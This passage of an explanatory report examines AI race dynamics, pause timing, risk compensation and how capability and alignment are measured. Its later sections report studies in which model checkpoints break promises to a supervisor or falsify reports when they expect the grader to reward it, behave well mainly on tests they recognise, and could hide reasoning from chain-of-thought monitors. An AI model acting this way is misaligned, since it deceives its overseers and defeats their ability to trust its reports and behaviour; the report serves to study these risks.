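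Even then, the pause comes early in terms of capability. At month 9.2, the lab is just over halfway through the 18 months but has climbed only 18 percent of the capability scale. Compared with a pause at the start, the yield is about 22 percent higher, and about 14 percent more of what the lab learns will still work at the end. Together, these two gains give the final model about 39 percent more protection for the same length of pause.

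Pausing too late raises the risk more than pausing too early. If the yield triples and half of the knowledge fades, pausing immediately instead of in month 9.2 raises the risk by about 3 points. If the yield is constant and all of the knowledge transfers, waiting until month 9.2 raises it by about 9 points, from 15 to 24 percent. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely and had to choose between these dates should therefore pause immediately.

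The drawback of waiting is that a pause cannot reduce the risk a lab has already taken. In the main scenario, a pause in month 15 would still leave the 29 percent risk taken up to then, even if it removed all remaining danger.

A limit on the monthly hazard can shift the best date in either direction. Suppose the yield triples, half of the knowledge fades and the regulator sets a limit of 0.15 a month for all labs together. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the lab within the limit. If the pause starts earlier, 12 months of research yield too little lasting knowledge to protect people from the final models, and if it starts later, the lab breaks the limit before the pause begins. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43 points instead of the 48 possible at month 9.2. With a limit of 0.30, the lab can still start at month 9.2.

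### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

Bostrom would hurry to AGI and then pause, while in Gan's main scenario it is better to pause at the start of takeoff. Most of the difference comes from how much researchers can learn before the strongest systems exist. In Bostrom's multiphase scenarios, a month of safety work removes between 0.4 and 0.9 percent of the risk before AGI. Once AGI exists, it removes almost 10 percent a month for a few months, then about 2 percent, then less than 1. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent throughout. Gan's lab therefore makes progress almost as fast at the start as Bostrom's researchers do at their peak, and its progress doesn't slow as the easy problems are solved.

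Under Bostrom's assumptions, Gan's formula also favors a late pause, as Bostrom advises. Suppose hazards follow the same path as in Gan's main scenario, but research during a pause produces only a twentieth as much knowledge before month 12 as after it. A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved into safety, then lowers the risk only from 75 to 72 percent. The same pause starting in month 12 lowers it to 31 percent. A tripling of the research yield over the whole takeoff is far too gradual to have this effect.

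The value of a pause also depends on whether its findings transfer to later systems. In Bostrom's model, researchers spend the pause studying the system that people will launch, so their findings don't have to apply to a much stronger one. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses early still has a series of stronger models to build, and its findings would have to apply to those. Bostrom has no separate term for transfer, but the slow safety progress before AGI in his model could reflect it, since researchers might learn a great deal about today's systems that doesn't apply to AGI.

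Gan and Bostrom also define the timing of a pause differently. Gan places it relative to a takeoff that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering, while Bostrom places it relative to AGI, which he deliberately leaves undefined. If AI that fully automates software engineering counts as AGI, both favour a pause at about the same moment. They disagree sharply if AGI means something close to the end of Gan's takeoff, when simply having the model is very dangerous.

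The danger of a pause depends partly on what the lab does with its newest model in the meantime. Gan's state hazard comes from models in use, whereas Bostrom wants the pause to come before full deployment. If the lab could keep the model contained while studying it, the hazard of pausing would be lower. In month 17 of Gan's scenario, containment would have to remove about 70 percent of that hazard for a pause with the usual safety effort to be worthwhile. By then, the lab would already have run a 52 percent risk of catastrophe.

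## How does competition change the race?

A lab with a 12-month lead can pause for only 12 months before its rivals catch up. In the meantime, competition speeds up capability growth and lowers the share of effort that developers put into safety. Both changes reduce the safety margin, because the difficulty of alignment at each capability level stays the same.

Competition can speed up capability growth and reduce safety research, and the two effects multiply. Suppose developers without rivals add one unit of safety knowledge for each unit of capability. If competition leads them to double the speed of capability growth and halve their safety research, they add only a quarter of a unit for each unit of capability. If the difficulty curve has a slope of one half, so that each unit of capability requires half a unit more safety knowledge, they would keep up without competition but fall behind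 with it.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that faster development does damage even if safety research continues as before, because researchers have less time with each generation of models. Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Much of this research involves testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a warning from these tests does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

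### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

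The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. A harder alignment problem has the same effect as a smaller µ. If full safety lowered a team's score by two points instead of one, differences in skill would matter half as much.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains ε × se/µ. It also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

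s = µ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is one half and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If alignment were half as hard, µ would be 2 and both teams would take every precaution.

When teams know more, they behave differently. A team that knows only its own skill takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win only if (1 − e)s is at least as much, so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

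| Importance of skill, µ | Teams | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race in this model is always safest when teams don't know how skilled they are, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to cut safety. Extra teams usually add danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

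Lower enmity between teams makes disaster less likely and can change whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own skill and 42 percent if all skills are public.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so.

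### How much faster do rival labs go?

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not represent time, and its teams choose their level of safety only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds three rival labs to Gan's takeoff model. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety and chooses a constant share for capability research, so competition affects only speed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

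A lab deciding whether to delay another month weighs the reduction in hazard against what it would lose by waiting. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the only loss is that profits arrive a month later, and Gan discounts profits at 0.25 percent a month. The rule should therefore slow the labs until another month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025.

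A lab that decides alone demands a much larger saving. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since its rivals bear the rest, and delay also lowers its odds of winning. With N labs, a discount rate r, a prize share π and a sensitivity κ of the odds to each month of head start, it accepts a month of delay only if the saving is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

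That is 33 times the saving required under a common rule. The resulting speeds and risks are very different:

| Arrangement | Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
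| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input, because Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half of their compute into capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The calculation does show that impatience and shared risk would not be enough to make labs put that much compute into it without a prize for arriving early.

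The prize's share of the danger is harder to determine because it depends on which change comes first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk would already fall to 33 percent, and the prize would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, but only 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

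Competition does this damage only because delay gives labs time for safety research that protects later models. If that research gave no protection, even labs under a common rule would have no reason to slow down. The more protection each month of research gives, the more labs can lose by racing.

One lab can't recover much of that loss alone. If it cuts capability research to the common-rule level, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, about a quarter of the way to what a common rule would achieve. If a lab holds back only slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is large enough compared with the rest of the labs' value, and speed up when it is smaller.

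In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

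Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers risk when the number of firms is below the same critical number and raises risk when it is above. Dziuda explains that when there are few firms, they can put extra resources into safety as well as capability. Limits on compute could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The model also gives more reason for hope about individual restraint than Gan's does, because rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to doing so.

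Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower. It finds that a monthly risk cap on the leader's labs can lower the danger from those labs but raise the danger worldwide, because the cap slows the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

### Does a greater danger slow the race?

One might expect developers to hold back if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy AGI first. It is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser, costs I to deploy, and is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, each side suffers damage D. The payoffs are

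first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

With I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, players rush to deploy once V passes 20, although deployment isn't worthwhile until V passes 120. Doubling the damage D raises the second threshold to 220 and leaves the first at 20. Harder alignment also widens the gap between them. With π = 0.25 and D back at 100, the thresholds are 40 and 340.

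A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it expects a 60 percent chance of alignment from its own system and 50 percent from the rival's, going first appears to reduce its expected loss by 10 percent of D. With D at 100, that reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. This reason gets stronger the more the player fears catastrophe.

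The damage cancels because Tan assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. He defends this by saying that the race has already begun. But if one side's restraint led the other to wait too, both could use the time for safety research, and waiting would reduce the expected damage. The size of D would then matter, as it does in Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff, where neither side suffers the damage unless one strikes.

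*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and respond to it. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g < 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, which is the margin condition with two developers. Beyond that, the hazard depends on how far the firm is above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

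A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to a constant λ above the threshold. If strategies depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot stay at the threshold for good.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the threshold.
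- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the threshold, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

The factor 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by staying at the threshold. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger is enough to sustain restraint.

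In this model, greater danger does slow the race, as does faster safety research. But if capability starts far above the threshold, even firms following the cautious strategy will race, because waiting for safety to catch up would lose them too much profit and carry too much risk. The model's main weakness is that g is fixed, so competition can't divert effort from safety research as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

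Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If a firm can hide new models until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain at middling levels of danger. Knowing a rival's progress helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can act on it later, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can use what they know only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

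*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a result between the two views. It models two firms that can test a product or learn from a rival's release. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to holding back too much in the hope of learning from each other. When it rises further, both wait, as they would if they cooperated. Firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe product, so it fits ordinary failures better than an irreversible loss of control.

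### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Developers may respond to better safety methods by building more dangerous systems. Economists call this risk compensation. Philip Trammell's essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Peltzman, which found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

The effect doesn't require a rival. In Trammell's basic model, a single lab takes the amount of safety work S as given and chooses capability C to maximise

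e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

In this model, a lab with safety work S chooses its capability C to maximize e^(−C/S) × (C + k). The first factor is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The second is what survival is worth to the lab, where k is the value of life without AI compared with a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. If k is zero, doubling safety work makes the lab double its capability, so the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or 37 percent. With a steeper difficulty curve, more safety work still wouldn't improve the odds. If the danger rose with the square of capability, the lab would choose a capability that left a 61 percent chance of survival, whatever the value of S.

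When life without AI is better than a catastrophe, safety work can reduce the chance of survival, because it leads a lab to build something it otherwise wouldn't have built. Once the lab reaches the limit of what it can build, safety work improves the chance of survival again. The table assumes that k is 1 and the limit is 3.

| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Probability of survival |
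|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 (the limit) | 47% |
| 8 | 3 (the limit) | 69% |
| 16 | 3 (the limit) | 83% |

A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that AI developers may already be in the situation shown in the last rows. Compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that safety concerns keep developers well below what they could otherwise build. If they are already going at full speed, better safety methods can't make them go faster. Trammell accepted that there was little restraint at the time but expected more once systems offered great benefits along with great risks.

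Gan's racing labs fall between these cases, since they use half of their compute for capability research and could use more. He varies the productivity of safety research and lets the three labs adjust their speed:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their speed | Research share they choose | Risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| As fitted | 75% | 50% | 75% |
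| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Double | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Better research still lowers the risk, but the labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of that reduction by going faster, because less hazard remains for another month of delay to remove. They also speed up when research is less productive, because each month of delay then provides less protection.

Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the three labs would move all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

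Compensation is harmless if developers know exactly where the danger starts and stay below it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that stay at the threshold turn every gain in safety into faster capability growth, and the hazard remains zero. Compensation does the most harm when developers overestimate their protection. Suppose k is zero in Trammell's model and there is no limit on capability. A lab that has 2 units of safety but believes it has 4 will choose a capability of 4, and its chance of survival will be 14 percent instead of 37.

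## What do measurements show about the real curves?

The capability levels, safety stocks and requirements in these models are assumed values. Researchers have started to measure some of the real quantities, mostly those for capability. But measurement needs a scale, and there are good reasons to doubt that either capability or safety has one.

### Can capability and safety be single numbers?

A claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no such scale. Every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, so it can overstate improvement in some parts of the range and understate it in others.

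Race models can work with only an ordering of capability levels from weaker to stronger. Squaring every level, as in the growth-rate example, doesn't change the requirement on any given date, so the safety margin stays the same. The hazard also stays the same, because a lab still crosses the same levels and spends the same time at each.

The choice of labels affects forecasts. If the requirement was 1, 2 and 3 at the first three levels, a straight line gives 6 at the sixth. With the squared labels, those three levels become 1, 4 and 9 and the sixth becomes 36, so a straight line through the last two known points gives 8.4 at the sixth level. The data don't favour either forecast.

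Uneven abilities are a more serious problem, because they can make it impossible to rank two models overall. One may be better at finding software vulnerabilities and the other at persuading people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A system could therefore be dangerous in one field while its average ability still looked modest. But METR also found similar exponential trends in several fields, at different absolute levels. If abilities rise together, a single number can show how fast they are rising, though not which dangers have arrived.

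One kind of safety work cannot always replace another. Suppose a model needs 5 units of monitoring and 5 of alignment training, and its developer has 9 and 1. The total matches the required 10, but alignment training is 4 units short. Different kinds of safety work also matter at different times. Reading a model's reasoning may protect people today and stop working later, whereas a theory of how goals carry over to new situations may add little until much stronger systems exist.

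If the total stock is smaller than the total requirement, at least one part must be too small. But one part can still be too small even when the total is large enough. A model with a single scale is therefore more trustworthy when it shows that a plan fails than when it shows that one succeeds.

### How fast capability grows

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve for the model's probability of success against human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

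The horizon describes how hard the tasks are that an AI can do, not how long the AI works on them. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 6.5 months over the whole record and 4.3 months since 2023, or roughly 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

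The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, which matters if a takeoff lasts 18 months. The growth rate could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, because the horizons on those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

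The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty is almost constant between 2 and 30 minutes and follows close to a straight line (on a logarithmic time scale) elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can thus keep doubling at a steady rate while the pace of underlying progress changes.

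The time-horizon scale may stop making sense for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that people can rarely split a one-hour task between them but can nearly always split a year-long project. If such projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't hold completely, but if it did, a modest rise in the measured horizon could bring a very large rise in what AI can do.

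Other evidence suggests that the horizon overstates current abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about five doublings, or 18 months, behind the benchmarks. Naam also reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate how fast abilities are improving as well as current abilities.

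Work that depends on judgement is one likely reason. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Cotton-Barratt's expectation that automation will help capability research before safety research.

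Even on tasks with clear scores, progress depends on what developers train for. Epoch AI, a research institute, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one, an index built from unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

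### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the model undergoes any reinforcement learning. It is useful because it can still show improvement after models have solved a benchmark's hard questions.

In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

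There is a more ordinary explanation for the steep line than the start of a much faster capability path. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and idle compute all at once. If so, the line is steep because the company is catching up, and it should flatten. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it is true. The proposed mechanism resembles the compute overhang in models of a pause, except that the delay was not deliberate.

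The broader capability indexes, which combine many tests, did not show the same bend. METR researchers suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

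Loss also doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. A difficulty curve plotted against loss would put both models at the same level, although o3 is far more capable.

This matters for policy because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would in effect apply the safety margin level by level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's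 concerns. Labs held at a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Capability would then keep rising during the pause, or jump when it ended.

### Are stronger models better aligned?

Nothing on the safety side is measured as well as the time horizon. Barak drew the curves in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* from his intuitions in early 2026 and gives no numbers. He says measures of alignment have improved but names only one, compliance with a model's specification (the developer's document on how the model should behave). He considers honesty, reward hacking and resistance to adversarial users still unsolved.

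He thinks higher stakes have so far outweighed the improvement. Suppose serious failures fall from one task in 1,000 to one in 4,000, while the number of tasks grows tenfold. There would then be 2.5 times as many failures, even though the model is four times as reliable. If each task also matters more, the harm grows even faster.

Barak's best news is that alignment has kept improving even though AI has arguably passed the point where people alone can supervise it reliably. He connects this with how little models have schemed or colluded, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. If he is right, the difficulty curve did not jump at that point. He also warns that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

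*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for a weaker form of this problem. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

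To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users or developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. If the two copies wrote code in different styles, each following its grader, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The documents had to describe two parties with opposite wishes because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume users liked it too.

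The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, while their handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

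In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

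The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Training on reward hacking also strengthened the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

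These results give a reason to doubt that better compliance means better goals. If capability training makes good behaviour depend more on what a model predicts its grader will reward, compliance can improve while offering less protection in unsupervised settings. The results don't refute Barak, though, because the checkpoints had no safety training and came from a single training run rather than a series of released models, and the tests covered a narrow range of tasks.

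### When good test results mean little

A reward-seeking model that knows it is being tested has an incentive to behave well, and models are getting better at recognizing tests. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the temptation to misbehave looked planted.

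Passing alignment tests is weaker evidence of alignment if a model can recognise the tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or reward-seeking, and it passes ten independent tests in a row. An aligned model passes 95 percent of tests. A reward-seeking model also passes 95 percent of the tests it recognises, but only 40 percent of the rest.

| Share of tests that a reward-seeking model would recognise | Probability that the model is aligned after ten passes |
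|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 64% |
| All | 50% |

Passing ten safety tests is almost conclusive evidence that a model is safe if it can't recognise any of them as tests. If it recognises them all, the passes are worthless as evidence, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. A failure is still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test it recognises is unlikely to be safer when it isn't being tested.

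The trend across generations is ambiguous for the same reason. In this example, a reward-seeking model passes 40 percent of the tests if it recognises none of them, about 68 percent if it recognises half and 90 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If three successive generations had those scores, alignment would appear to rise quickly with capability, but the true slope of the safety line would be zero because the models' behaviour outside recognised tests had not changed.

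Training against bad behaviour has the same difficulty. It may teach a model that the grader punishes the behaviour in certain settings without changing the model's aims. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own method is also vulnerable, since in some of their examples models treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

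### Can people still read the reasoning?

Developers could settle some of these doubts by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor this way, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully worse. Reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and final answers.

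That study also found a safety tax that a developer could price. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model needs to write it down and doesn't tailor it for readers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed. But models may gain this control easily. In April, METR gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their reasoning, and their average control on other kinds of task rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent.

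By November, OpenAI's researchers were more pessimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Lower pretraining loss and some changes in architecture improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could improve models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

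This is one of the few findings that directly connect a measure of capability with weaker protection. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum essay by draganover (2026), gives further evidence that models with lower loss can do more without visible reasoning, and argues that every frontier lab should publish this relationship for its own models. If the relationship holds, the recent sharp fall in OpenAI's loss has also been weakening chain-of-thought monitoring faster than before. In Gan's equation, this would count as safety knowledge that fails to transfer, though nobody has converted it into a rate.

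Models already do some reasoning about graders that they don't write down. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent. They also cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

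In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Oversight and the capability gap

If people can't supervise strong models directly, they may have to rely on weaker AI systems that they trust. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to fit a curve to how well this works. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and rates both with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. If the overseer's score is E₁ and the other model's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

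1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 percent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues fitted skill at a particular oversight game as a function of general capability. The curve is flat while a model is too weak to play the game usefully, then rises in a straight line, and flattens once extra capability no longer helps. They validated the approach on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and applied it to four games that represent oversight problems.

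The slopes of the straight parts determine how oversight changes as AI improves. Suppose both models gain general capability at the same rate, and each point of it adds one point to the stronger model's score in the game but only 0.8 to the overseer's. An overseer that starts 100 points behind in the game wins 36 percent of the time. Its win rate falls to 24 percent after both models have gained 500 points of general capability, and to 15 percent after 1,000.

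The paper also studies chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points of general capability, it estimates these success rates:

| Oversight game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the systems under oversight are stronger.

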